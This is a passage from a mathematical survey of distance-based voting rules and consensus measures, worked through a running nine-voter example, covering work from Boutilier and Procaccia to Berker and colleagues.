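Each voter who has not yet come round costs society one unit of reward per period. If she moves with probability q in each period, the expected loss is

1 + γ(1 − q) + γ²(1 − q)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ + γq).

Boutilier and Procaccia choose q so that this loss equals d, the distance from her ballot to the nearest one with x on top:

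q = (1/d − (1 − γ)) / γ.

A larger distance means a slower change of mind. The total for a voter who never moved would be 1/(1 − γ), so every distance must be smaller than that. A γ close enough to 1 always satisfies this condition.

With n voters, the total value of always choosing x is n/(1 − γ), the value of permanent unanimity, minus the summed distances to unanimity behind x. The candidate nearest to unanimity therefore has the highest value. Boutilier and Procaccia proved that a rule is an optimal plan in this model if and only if it always elects a winner that U and the summed distance select.

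In the nine-voter election, with the swap distance and γ = 0.9, a voter who ranks the winner second moves at once (q = 1), and one who ranks the winner last moves with probability 4/9 in each period. Permanent unanimity would be worth 9/0.1 = 90.

| Winner | Reward in the first period | Total loss from waiting | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 10 | 80 |
| b | 2 | 7 | 83 |
| c | 3 | 10 | 80 |

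Candidate b has the fewest supporters at first, but the other seven voters all rank her second and support her after one period, so her total value is 2 + 0.9 × 90 = 83. With the discrete distance, every voter supports the winner after one period, whoever wins, so only the initial support matters and a has the highest value.

Switching to another winner later does not help, because b remains the nearest to unanimity as voters move to it. When a voter moves to b, her distance to b falls to zero, and by the triangle inequality her distance to any other candidate cannot fall by more.

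Veto does not fit this model. Its pseudodistance between a voter who ranks x second and one who ranks x first is zero, but in the model a voter who ranks x second already adds one unit in the first period. All scoring rules that give first place more points than second do fit.

### What the dynamic answer assumes

The equivalence holds because Boutilier and Procaccia derive the speeds from the distance, so even a strange distance has a matching, if strange, model of how voters change their minds. The theorem turns the choice between distances into a question about voters' behaviour, but it does not show which distance is right. Supporters of Borda should expect people who ranked the winner last to come round to her more slowly than those who ranked her second, while supporters of plurality should expect no difference. Boutilier and Procaccia present their result as a "proof of concept" and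 note that designers of artificial agents could build in the required behaviour.

Real voters may not grow to like a winner. If some become disillusioned with whoever holds office, the reward from keeping the same winner shrinks over time, and alternating winners may be the best plan.

The reward is also questionable because it counts a converted voter as fully as an original supporter, so part of b's advantage is that her opponents give in quickly. Boutilier and Procaccia suggest letting different kinds of voters change their minds in different ways. But a voter who changes her mind more slowly is then farther from every candidate except her favourite, so the most stubborn voters would have the most influence. Under the probabilistic reading, by contrast, extra weight goes to voters who are more often right.

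The result covers only U and the sum, which let us treat each voter separately. Under M or C, whether a candidate has reached a consensus depends on all the ballots together, and Boutilier and Procaccia expect the result to be hard to extend to these classes. Their theorem therefore does not cover Dodgson's rule, which uses C. Dodgson's rule also cannot be a maximum likelihood estimator of the best candidate from independent votes, because it is not consistent.

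## Shares of the electorate, other ballots and other outcomes, 2013–2023

Boutilier and Procaccia's model tracks each voter from one ballot to the next. That is impossible with a secret ballot, and most voting rules don't need it, because their winner depends only on the share of voters who submitted each ranking. *Distance Rationalization of Anonymous and Homogeneous Voting Rules* (Hadjibeyli and Wilson, 2016) uses this to represent profiles as points and rules as maps. Other researchers kept the lists of ballots but let voters approve candidates instead of ranking them, or let the outcome be a ranking or a committee.

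### Profiles as points

With three candidates there are six rankings, so a profile can be written as a list of six shares that add up to 1. The nine-voter election has 4/9 for a>b>c, 3/9 for c>b>a, 2/9 for b>c>a and 0 for the other three. All such lists form a five-dimensional simplex (a generalised triangle) with six corners. At each corner every voter submits the same ranking, so the corners are the class S. The profiles in which everyone ranks a first lie on the edge between the corners a>b>c and a>c>b.

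This map can represent only rules that treat voters alike and are homogeneous. That excludes M-Borda and Dodgson's rule, whose winners can change if we copy every ballot the same number of times.

A votewise distance compares each voter's ballot in one profile with the same voter's ballot in the other, so it is positive when two voters exchange ballots, although the shares do not change. To remove this effect, Hadjibeyli and Wilson consider every way of matching the ballots of one profile with those of the other, and take the smallest total distance. In their example, two voters rank a>b>c and three rank b>a>c, and the target has two b>a>c ballots and three c>b>a ballots. Leaving two b>a>c ballots alone and changing the other three takes 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 swaps. Changing all five also takes 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. No matching takes fewer, so the distance is 8/5 of a swap per voter. Under the discrete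 distance, the first matching is better because it changes only three ballots, and the distance is 3/5.

This is the earth mover's distance, which mathematicians also call the Wasserstein distance. Think of each ranking as a pile of earth whose size is its share. The distance is the least work that turns one set of piles into the other:

W(x, y) = the minimum of the sum of A(r, s)·d(r, s) over all pairs of rankings r and s,

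where A(r, s) is the share of the electorate that moves from r to s. The movements must use up exactly the shares in x and produce exactly the shares in y. Hadjibeyli and Wilson proved that a summed votewise distance, divided by the number of voters, becomes W on the simplex. For other p-norms, one raises d to the power p and takes the p-th root of the result. (The number of voters then needs the same root. Their text divides by the number itself, which is right only for the sum.)

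For the nine-voter election, unanimity behind b costs the following.

| Ballot | Share | Nearest ballot with b on top | Swaps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a>b>c | 4/9 | b>a>c | 1 | 4/9 |
| c>b>a | 3/9 | b>c>a | 1 | 3/9 |
| b>c>a | 2/9 | b>c>a | 0 | 0 |

The total is 7/9 of a swap per voter, compared with 10/9 for a and for c. These are the 7, 10 and 10 swaps divided by nine, so they are the same for nine million voters in the same proportions. This suits Nurmi's aim of measuring how much a group disagrees, since the raw number of swaps grows with the size of the group.

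One could also measure the straight-line distance between points in the simplex. With S, this elects the top candidate of the most common ranking, because the squared distance from a profile to the corner for ranking r is a constant minus twice r's share. Any other p-norm applied to the shares gives the same result. All corners of the simplex are equally far apart, so this measure ignores that a>b>c is more similar to b>a>c than to c>b>a.

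### Thin ties and thick ties

Ties should be rare in a large electorate. On the simplex, this means ties should form thin borders between the candidates' regions, so that a slight change in the shares breaks them. Under some rules, however, ties fill whole regions.

Hadjibeyli and Wilson proved that ties are thin if we combine U or S with a true distance between rankings and the sum or any other finite p-norm. The reason is that each score is a weighted sum of the shares, so a tie between two outcomes satisfies a linear equation. Under Borda, for instance, a and b tie exactly when

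share(a>b>c) + 2·share(a>c>b) + share(c>a>b) = share(b>a>c) + 2·share(b>c>a) + share(c>b>a).

In the nine-voter election the left side is 4/9 and the right side 7/9.

Combining the maximum norm with S and the swap distance gives the rule Kemeny∞, which Elkind and colleagues suspected was hard to compute. If every possible ranking has at least one supporter, all the candidates tie, because whatever common ranking we choose, some voter submitted its reverse. The rule is therefore nearly useless when there are few candidates and many voters.

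Copeland's rule has thick ties because its pseudodistance is coarse. In the circular election from Dodgson's time (four voters for a>b>c, three for b>c>a and two for c>a>b), each candidate wins one head-to-head vote, so all three tie. With millions of voters in the same proportions, a few thousand could change their ballots without reversing any majority or breaking the tie.

Using a true distance and the sum does not guarantee thin ties. In a city with a square grid of streets, if two cafés stand at the south-west and north-east corners of a block, everyone who lives north-west of that block has an equally long walk to both. The same thing can also happen with 100 ballots, the discrete distance, and a class that contains just two profiles.

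| Ballot | Profile that a wins | Profile that b wins | Actual election |
|---|---|---|---|
| a>b>c | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| b>a>c | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| c>a>b | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| c>b>a | 25 | 25 | 40 |

Both consensus profiles are 30 ballots away, so a and b tie. If the first two numbers in the last column were 15 and 5, both distances would still be 30. Hadjibeyli and Wilson proved that for every summed votewise distance that is a true distance, some class of isolated profiles leads to a tied region like this. They concede that such classes are unnatural. In the example, c cannot win even though 80 voters rank it first. They knew of no natural rule with the defect, so I would read the theorem as a warning about proofs, since thin ties follow from U and S and not from adding up distances.

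Straight-line distance can also fail if the consensus profiles of different candidates come arbitrarily close to each other. Hadjibeyli and Wilson therefore recommend consensus classes that keep a gap between candidates, which rules out the Condorcet class. They find it strange to call a profile a consensus when it is almost a complete tie among all rankings. The majority class M fails for the same reason, since a profile in which 50.1% of voters rank a first can be nearly identical to one in which 50.1% rank b first.

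A gap is not necessary, because in their example the tied region disappears once all three candidates have matching sets of consensus profiles. They left open whether a rule that combines C with a true distance and treats candidates alike can have thick ties. Dodgson∞, discussed earlier under the maximum norm, shows that it can. With three candidates, it produces a three-way tie whenever the majorities form a cycle, and slight changes in the shares do not break the cycle. The question remains open for the sum, which is closer to Dodgson's own rule.

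### Adding the decided elections to the class

A rule can change if we expand its consensus class to include the profiles it already decides, as the five profiles along a road showed. Hadjibeyli and Wilson constructed an example of this with actual ballots.

Take 16 voters, and look only at elections in which a and b have equally many first places, or in which everyone ranks one of those two first. Candidate c is the consensus winner if nobody ranks a or b first. If everybody ranks one of them first, the one with more first places is the consensus winner. The distance is the number of steps between two elections without leaving this set, where a step changes at most two ballots. (Their text allows one ballot per step, but then the example doesn't work. All remaining profiles go to a fourth candidate and cannot be reached.)

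| First places for a, b and others | Steps to a win for a, or for b | Steps to a win for c | Winners | Steps for c with the larger class | Winners with the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 10 | 5 | 3 | c | 0 | c |
| 4, 4, 8 | 4 | 4 | a, b, c | 1 | c |
| 5, 5, 6 | 3 | 5 | a, b | 2 | c |
| 6, 6, 4 | 2 | 6 | a, b | 3 | a, b |

The larger class brings c's nearest victory closer but leaves those of a and b at the same distance, because a and b tie in all the elections near them. So c wins elections that she used to lose. Hadjibeyli and Wilson report that Borda, Kemeny and Copeland do not change in this way. But in general, every profile in a consensus class also helps determine who wins at nearby profiles.

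### Rankings as outcomes

Kemeny's method returns a whole ranking, and other rules can too. Hadjibeyli and Wilson let the outcome be an ordered list of the top s candidates, and define a consensus as an election in which all voters agree on that list. This consensus class is U when s = 1 and S when s is the number of candidates. In Pacuit's 21-voter election with the swap distance, B wins under U and C wins under S. C already wins at s = 2, because it takes 33 swaps to make every ballot begin with C>B and 34 to make every ballot begin with B>C.

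Andjiga, Mekuko and Moyouwou (2014), in *Metric rationalization of social welfare functions*, build the collective ranking one pair of candidates at a time. Society ranks x above y if the profile is closer to agreement in favour of x than to agreement in favour of y. They consider two kinds of agreement in favour of x, one where everyone ranks x first and one where everyone prefers x to y.

Under the discrete distance, agreement on first place ranks the candidates in the nine-voter election by their first places, a>c>b. Agreement on pairs follows the majority on each pair and gives the reverse, b>c>a. Under the swap distance, both kinds of agreement lead to the Borda order. If a voter ranks y three places above x, reversing them takes three swaps, so the difference between the total swaps needed in each direction equals the difference in Borda points. Putting a above b on every ballot takes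 3×1 + 2×2 = 7 swaps, and putting b above a takes 4. The difference is 3, which matches the Borda scores of 11 for b and 8 for a.

Andjiga and colleagues found that, without strong conditions on the distance, having such a rationale is essentially equivalent to satisfying the Pareto principle for rankings, which requires society to prefer x to y whenever everyone does. This result is as permissive as its counterpart, the theorem that almost every rule fits. Conditions such as neutrality, monotonicity and a distance that can be broken down into parts narrow the possible rules to two families of scoring methods.

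Bhattacharya and Gravel (2021) show that, for a class of distances they characterise, the majority relation is the preference with the smallest total distance to the voters' preferences, even when it is cyclic. This is easy to check with the swap distance, because we can settle each pair separately and siding with the majority contradicts fewer voters. In the circular election, the cycle contradicts 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 pairwise judgements, and the best ranking, a>b>c, contradicts 10. Kemeny's method accepts the extra contradiction to produce a usable order.

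### Approval ballots and committees

Under approval voting, each voter approves all the candidates she finds acceptable, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Elkind and colleagues rationalised the single-winner version in 2009. Nathan (2023) extended the result to committees of k members in *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting*. The benchmark is a profile in which every voter approves the whole committee, and the distance between two ballots is the number of candidates that appear on only one of them.

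This follows because each voter must add the committee members she has not approved, so with n voters the distance is n·k minus the committee's total approvals. If the nine voters approve their top two candidates, a has 4 approvals, b has 9 and c has 5. For a committee of two, {b, c} is at distance 18 − 14 = 4, {a, b} at 5 and {a, c} at 9.

Some variants give each approved candidate fewer points from longer ballots. In satisfaction approval voting, each voter splits one point equally among the candidates she approves. Other variants give each approved candidate 1/√s points from a ballot with s names, or more generally 1 divided by the p-th root of s. In one of Nathan's examples, three different candidates win under three values of p.

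For a single winner, a votewise distance works for all of these rules. Adding a name to a ballot that already has s names moves it a distance equal to the score each of those names gets from the ballot. The distance between two ballots is the smallest total over all sequences of additions and removals that turn one into the other. This is reasonable because adding a second name changes a ballot more than adding a tenth.

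This distance fails for committees of two or more, and no other distance between ballots that we add up over voters can replace it. Suppose three voters approve a and c, two approve only a, and two approve only b. When voters split their points, a has 3.5, b has 2 and c has 1.5, so the committee is {a, b}. If the two b voters move towards agreement on that committee by also approving a, b falls to 1 while c still has 1.5, and the committee becomes {a, c}. By the triangle inequality, this can never happen when we add up distances, because a voter who moves to her ballot in the nearest consensus profile brings that profile closer by at least as much as any other. Nathan thinks the seriousness of this depends on how people use the method. To me it looks like a fair complaint about the method itself, since two voters make a committee lose by approving all its members.

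### Where the scoring rules agree

U and S are uncontroversial because they are so narrow. One way to find a wider class is to look for profiles in which the usual rules agree. In a 2015 draft of their article, Hadjibeyli and Wilson define the "Lorenz consensus", in which every scoring rule elects the same single winner. This happens whenever one candidate has the most first places, the most places in the top two, and so on. The nine-voter election is not a Lorenz consensus, because candidate a has the most first places and candidate b has the most places in the top two.

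In *Level r Consensus and Stable Social Choice*, Mahajne, Nitzan and Volij (2014) define consensus around a ranking instead of a winner. A profile has level 1 consensus around a ranking if rankings fewer swaps away from it are at least as common as those further away, rankings at equal distance are equally common, and not all rankings are equally common.

| Ballot | Swaps from a>b>c | Voters |
|---|---|---|
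| a>b>c | 0 | 5 |
| a>c>b | 1 | 2 |
| b>a>c | 1 | 2 |
| c>a>b | 2 | 1 |
| b>c>a | 2 | 1 |
| c>b>a | 3 | 0 |

Higher levels are weaker because level r compares groups of r rankings, so a common ranking can make up for an uncommon one in its group. Mahajne and colleagues proved that, at every level, the majority preference between any two candidates matches the central ranking if the number of voters is odd. Their proof pairs each ballot that ranks b above a with the same ballot with the two swapped. If the central ranking has a above b, the swapped ballot is always closer to it, so more voters rank a above b.

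At the stronger levels, every scoring rule also elects the Condorcet winner, either alone or in a tie. At the weakest level, a scoring rule may not elect the Condorcet winner. For example, if three voters rank a>b>c, one ranks b>a>c, one ranks c>a>b and two rank b>c>a, then a beats each rival by four votes to three, but Borda elects b by 9 points to 8.

The theorem about scoring rules covers all levels up to (m−1)!, where m is the number of candidates. Poliakov (2016), in *Note on level r consensus*, showed that these levels are all equivalent to level 1, so the theorem is less general than it looks. A 12-voter profile that Mahajne and colleagues give as an example of level 2 without level 1 has both or neither, depending on whether a closer ranking must be strictly more common than a more distant one.

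Level-1 consensus is also extremely rare. In *Flexible Level-1 Consensus Ensuring Stable Social Choice*, Nitzan, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi (2017) tested 315 real profiles, including rankings of films, figure skaters and sushi, and found it in none of them. Level-1 consensus requires rankings equally distant from the central ranking to be equally common, which takes an exact coincidence in a large electorate. Their "Flexible Consensus" drops this condition and requires only that no ranking be more common than one closer to the centre. The top candidate in the central ranking still gets the highest score under every scoring rule and loses no head-to-head vote.

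Of the 315 profiles, 39 meet the weaker condition, and all of them come from a set of 100 in which people ranked three films. None of the 100 profiles with four films meets it. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance of meeting the condition is at least 1 in 30 with three candidates. With four, the paper's formula gives a lower bound of only about 1 in 70 trillion, although the figure in its text is 1 in a trillion.

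Mahajne and colleagues present their condition as a restriction on which profiles can occur, and contrast it with distance methods, which work for any profile. The condition could also define a consensus class, since supporters of plurality, Borda and Kemeny would all accept its winners. But nearly every real election would still lie outside that class, and the winner of such an election would depend on the distance used.

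## Comparing voters with one another instead of with a benchmark, 2008–2026

Distance rationalisation compares voters with a form of agreement chosen in advance. The same distances between ballots can also compare voters with each other, without a consensus class. The nine-voter election has 36 pairs of voters. Twelve pairs have one a>b>c voter and one c>b>a voter, whose ballots are 3 swaps apart. Eight pairs have one a>b>c voter and one b>c>a voter, 2 swaps apart, and six have one c>b>a voter and one b>c>a voter, 1 swap apart. The other ten pairs have identical ballots. The distances add up to 36 + 16 + 6 = 58, a mean of 1.61 out of a possible 3, so two randomly chosen voters agree on about 46% of the comparisons between candidates on average.

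### Measures of cohesion

Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2008), in *The Measurement of Consensus*, proposed that a measure of agreement should treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. If a voter swaps two neighbouring candidates in her ranking, the effect on the measure should not depend on how anyone orders other pairs. The swap should raise the measure if she joins the majority of the other voters on that pair, and leave it unchanged if the others are evenly split.

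They proved that a measure with these properties depends only on the margins of the head-to-head votes. In the nine-voter election, the margins are 1 for b over a, 1 for c over a and 3 for b over c. Further conditions narrow the choice to a family with a single parameter, and two of its members have a simple meaning:

- Average sigma is the mean margin as a share of the voters. Here it is (1 + 1 + 3)/(3×9) = 5/27, or about 0.19.
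- Corrected average tau is the mean of the squared shares, here (1 + 1 + 9)/(3×81) = 11/243, or about 0.05.

Both are 1 when all ballots are identical and 0 when every head-to-head vote is a tie.

Corrected average tau is a rescaled version of the pair total. A contest that ends five to four has 5×4 = 20 pairs of voters who disagree about it, so the three contests have 20 + 20 + 18 = 58 such pairs. The correction is needed because the plain average changes when we copy the ballots. If two voters submit one ranking and a third submits its reverse, the average agreement is 1/3, but after we copy every ballot once, it rises to 7/15. The corrected measure is 1/9 in both cases.

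The two measures can differ on whether one group is more united than another. In one group of nine voters, six rank a>b>c and three rank c>b>a, so all three pairwise margins are 3. In another, four rank a>b>c, four c>a>b and one b>a>c, so the margins are 7, 1 and 1. Average sigma is 1/3 for both groups. Corrected average tau is 0.11 for the first and 0.21 for the second, because it squares the margins and so gives extra weight to the contest between a and b, on which the second group is nearly unanimous.

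Average sigma also measures how close the voters are, on average, to the majority relation. In the nine-voter election, the majority's verdicts contradict 11 of the 27 individual judgements, and average sigma is 1 − 2×11/27. In *Is the Preference of the Majority Representative?*, the working paper behind their result on the majority relation, Bhattacharya and Gravel (2019) distinguish their approach from distance rationalisation because it needs only distances between preferences, not between profiles.

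*Pairwise dichotomous cohesiveness measures* applies the idea to yes/no ballots, using the chance that two random voters agree about a random option. If the nine voters approve their top two candidates, a has 4 approvals, b has 9 and c has 5. The chance of agreement is 1 − (4×5 + 9×0 + 5×4)/(3×36), or 63%. The measure needs only the number of approvals for each option, so it works where individual ballots are unavailable. A variant needs only percentages, so it can measure cohesion in Italian referendums.

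### Why cohesion cannot name a winner

If we exchange the names a and b on all nine ballots, the pair total is still 58, but the Borda winner changes from b to a. A method that uses only the total must give the same result however we rename the candidates. If it also treats the candidates alike, that result must be a tie between all three. Using all 36 distances would not help, because renaming the candidates leaves them unchanged. Reversing every ballot also leaves them unchanged, so we cannot tell from the distances whether everyone ranks a candidate first or last.

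*Measuring social consensus* (Flater, 2024) separates measuring agreement from the rule that turns the measurement into a decision. An evenly divided vote shows that there is no consensus, so a tie is not a defect in the measure. Election law must still provide a way to fill the office, which is sometimes a coin toss.

The distance to a benchmark can also measure disagreement, as Nurmi proposed, but the result depends on the voting rule. For the nine voters, the distance is 7 swaps under Borda and 11 under Kemeny. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz call this route "indirect" because it requires choosing a rule first. Their measures can be used to compare how divided two committees are, even if the committees would never agree on a voting rule. A benchmark is still needed to find the candidate the voters could unite behind with the least change.

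### Comparing each voter with a reference ranking

Alcantud, de Andrés Calle and Cascón take a middle course in *Consensus and the Act of Voting*. They apply a voting rule to obtain a collective ranking, then calculate the average share of comparisons on which a voter agrees with it. They argue that agreement matters for what it lets a group decide. Suppose 99 of 100 voters prefer x to y, but the group acts only by unanimous consent. Two random voters agree 98% of the time, yet the group cannot act.

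The choice of rule can greatly affect how many individual judgements the result matches. In the nine-voter election, Copeland's ranking, b>c>a, matches 16 of the 27 judgements (59%). Borda puts b first and ties a and c, which matches only 11 (41%), because a tie between a and c matches no ballot that puts one above the other.

Ties can also make the measure fall when voters move closer together. Suppose three voters rank a>b>c, c>b>a and a>c>b. The Borda order is a>c>b, and the measure is 2/3. If the first voter switches to a>c>b, she now agrees with the other two that c ranks above b, and the pair total falls from 6 swaps to 4. But a and c now tie under Borda, and the measure falls to 5/9. Alcantud and colleagues acknowledge that their measures violate the monotonicity condition of Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz.

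They see an advantage in a case where averaging over pairs of voters misses a difference in cohesion. One group submits a>b>c twice and b>c>a once, and another submits a>b>c, a>c>b and b>a>c. The distances between pairs of voters sum to 4 in both groups. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz argued in a later paper that the second group is more cohesive, and the Borda-based measure gives it the higher score, 7/9 against 5/9. However, this result depends on a tie between the Borda scores of a and b in the first group. With Copeland as the reference, both groups score 7/9.

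Reference-based measures are also neutral, so renaming the candidates does not change them. But they don't have to identify a winner, because the rule that supplied the reference has already selected one.

### From pairs of voters to Kemeny's ranking

The pair total does put limits on how far the voters are from a common ranking. Let n be the number of voters, P the sum of the distances over all pairs, and K the Kemeny total, the smallest possible total distance from the ballots to a single ranking r. By the triangle inequality, any two ballots vᵢ and vⱼ satisfy

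d(vᵢ, vⱼ) ≤ d(vᵢ, r) + d(r, vⱼ).

If we add this up over all pairs, each voter appears in n − 1 of them, so P ≤ (n − 1)K.

For the other limit, we can try each ballot in turn as the common ranking. Its total distance from all the ballots is at least K. Adding these totals for all n ballots counts every pair twice, so the average is 2P/n, and K cannot be larger than that. Together,

P/(n − 1) ≤ K ≤ 2P/n.

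For the nine voters this gives 7.25 ≤ 11 ≤ 12.9.

Two elections with three voters show that P does not determine K. In the first, two voters rank a>b>c and one ranks c>b>a. In the second, the ballots are a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b. P is 6 in both, so K lies between 3 and 4. K is 3 in the first election and 4 in the second, where the majorities form a cycle and every common ranking contradicts at least one of them. Both limits can therefore be reached, and P alone does not determine whether there is a cycle.

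The limits are useful because P is easy to compute and K is not. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) shows that the problem is already NP-hard with three voters, whereas earlier proofs needed at least four. With two voters the problem is trivial, since either ballot is an optimal common ranking.

### Electing the most representative ballot

The second half of that argument suggests a rule that chooses the ballot with the smallest total distance from all the others. Two voters in the nine-voter election submitted Kemeny's ranking, b>c>a, so the rule selects it and b wins.

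Endriss and Grandi, in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters*, study rules that return one voter's ballot when a group must answer several linked yes/no questions. Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. If one judge answers yes to all three questions, another says yes only to validity, and the third says yes only to breach, majorities find a valid contract and a breach but no liability. A rule that returns one judge's answers cannot produce this contradiction. It is also much easier to compute than a search through all consistent sets of answers. Grandi (2014), in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voter*, names two versions. The average-voter rule chooses the ballot closest to all the ballots, and the majority-voter rule chooses the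 one closest to the majority's verdicts.

Rankings have a guarantee too. *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation* (2012) notes that, by the triangle inequality, the ballot nearest to Kemeny's ranking has a total of at most 2K. The limits above give a slightly better guarantee, because the best ballot's total is at most 2P/n and therefore at most 2K(n − 1)/n. With three voters, this is 4K/3.

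This worst case occurs, for example, when three voters rank six candidates, from best to worst, as bacdef, abdcef and abcdfe. Any two of these ballots are 2 swaps apart, so each has a total of 4 and all three tie. Candidate b can therefore win, although two voters rank a first and the third ranks a second. Kemeny's method chooses abcdef, which has a total of 3 and which nobody submitted.

With five voters, b can win outright. Suppose two voters submit bacdefgh and the other three submit abdcefgh, abcdfegh and abcdefhg. The first ballot has a total distance of 6 and each of the other three has 8, so b wins alone even though three of the five voters rank a first. This happens because the two b voters submit identical ballots, while the three a voters submit slightly different ones. Kemeny's ranking, abcdefgh, has a total distance of 5 and puts a on top.

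The rule is therefore incompatible with the classes M and C, so no distance can rationalise it with either. It is compatible with S and U, because if every voter has the same favourite, so does whichever ballot the rule selects. The rule finds a winner without a benchmark, but it may not elect a candidate whom a majority ranks first.

### Distances between whole elections

Distance rationalisation compares profiles with the same candidates and the same voters, so it cannot be used to tell whether a council election resembles a poll about films. Faliszewski and colleagues, inspired by distance rationalisation, solve this for elections of the same size. They rename the candidates of one election, match its voters with those of the other, and add up the distances between matched ballots. The distance between the elections is the smallest total over all renamings and matchings.

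The circular election that illustrated Dodgson's rule has four a>b>c ballots, three b>c>a and two c>a>b. It takes 3 swaps to turn the nine-voter election in which b beats every rival into this one. Two c>b>a voters swap b and a, and the third swaps c and b. No renaming brings the two elections closer. So an election with a Condorcet winner and one without can have very similar structures.

This distance is zero exactly when the elections are identical apart from names, which is easy to check. We match one ballot from the first election with each ballot of the second in turn. Each match determines how all the candidates are renamed, so with nine voters there are at most nine renamings to try.

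The distance is hard to calculate in general. If all voters in the second election submit the same ranking, renaming the candidates can turn it into any other, so the smallest total is the Kemeny total. A fast method for calculating these distances would therefore also solve Kemeny's problem quickly. Even rough approximations are probably impractical to compute for large elections, and studies that use the exact distances have kept to about 10 candidates and 100 voters. Other studies use simpler distances to draw "maps of elections", on which similar elections appear as nearby points. These maps can show, for example, whether a real election resembles those that a statistical model of voters generates.

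A distance that ignores candidates' names cannot identify a winner. If we combined it with the class U, renaming the candidates would turn any profile that a wins unanimously into one that b wins unanimously, and the distance between the two profiles would be zero. All candidates would then have the same score in every election.

### Camps of voters

Distances can also be used to divide voters into groups. In *Metric Geometry for Ranking-Based Voting*, Duchin and Tapp (2026) look for a small number of central rankings that minimise the total distance from each ballot to its nearest centre. With one centre and the swap distance, this is Kemeny's problem. With two centres, the best choice for the nine-voter election is a>b>c and c>b>a, and the total falls from 11 to 2. The two b>c>a voters join the second group, one swap from its centre. Candidate b, who beats both rivals head to head and is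 the compromise found by a search for the nearest consensus, ranks first in neither centre. The two centres show a division that the nearest consensus does not, but they do not settle who should win.

Duchin and Tapp tested this method, which uses no information about parties, on 1,070 Scottish local elections. Voters there can leave candidates unranked, so a pair of candidates that one voter orders and another leaves tied counts as half a disagreement. In the Pentland Hills ward of Edinburgh in 2017, 11,315 voters chose between seven candidates. Under a version of Spearman's footrule, the best two centres split them into groups of 6,513 and 4,802. One centre lists only the two Conservatives, and the other begins with the two Scottish National Party candidates. A third centre lists a Liberal Democrat followed by a Labour candidate.

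The choice of distance mattered less than in the small examples. In 74.6% of the elections, the most representative ballot is the same under the swap distance and the version of the footrule. In the nine-voter election, the two distances select different ballots, just as Litvak's and Kemeny's rules elect different winners there. Duchin and Tapp also proved that if every ballot is within r of one of two centres that are more than 10r apart, both distances divide the ballots into the same two camps when we minimise the largest distance to a centre.

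### Choosing a rule by its consistency

Comparing groups of voters can also help to choose a voting rule. Berker and colleagues start from peer-review experiments in which two panels judge the same papers, and differences between their decisions show how arbitrary the process is. Their method, Aggregation by Consistency, randomly splits the voters into two halves and applies each rule on a list to both. It measures the swap distance between the two collective rankings, with half a point for a tie, and selects the rule with the smallest average distance over all possible splits.

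The list must contain only rules that treat candidates alike. Otherwise a rule that always returned the same ranking would be perfectly consistent.

For the nine-voter election, with three scoring rules on the list, the averages are as follows.

| Rule | Average distance between the halves | Winner with all nine voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1.87 | a |
| Borda | 1.74 | b |
| Veto | 0.85 | b |

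The method selects veto. Nobody ranks b last, so under veto both halves put b first unless one half contains all four voters who rank c last or all five who rank a last. Under plurality, a has only one more first place than c, so the two halves can never order a and c the same way.

Berker and colleagues give an example with the opposite result. One third of the voters rank a>b>c, one third a>c>b and one third b>c>a, so each candidate is ranked last equally often. If one half of the voters ranks a last more often than b, the other half ranks b last more often than a, so the average distance for veto is at least 1.5. Under plurality, both halves nearly always put a and b above c, and the average is at most about 1.3.

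Comparing voters with one another shows how much the result depends on which voters happened to take part, something a consensus class cannot do. But a rule's consistency does not explain why its winner should win. Veto is the most consistent rule for the nine voters, yet rationalising it with U requires a pseudodistance in which a voter's first and second choices are interchangeable.

The method's choice depends on which positions in the ballots carry information. If the order below first place is pure noise, evenly balanced across the voters, the method selects plurality from any finite list of scoring rules that includes plurality, provided that plurality produces no ties and there are enough copies of the ballots. Berker and colleagues proved that a method that selects the rule whose outcome gives the voters the most total utility cannot always do this, however one defines utility. If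 every voter reverses her ballot, their method also reverses its choice, so the nine voters would then get plurality instead of veto.

Because of this flexibility, when a voter moves a candidate up, the method may switch to a rule that ranks the candidate lower, even if every rule on the list is monotone. Berker and colleagues proved that every method that treats voters alike and reverses its choice when all ballots are reversed has this flaw.
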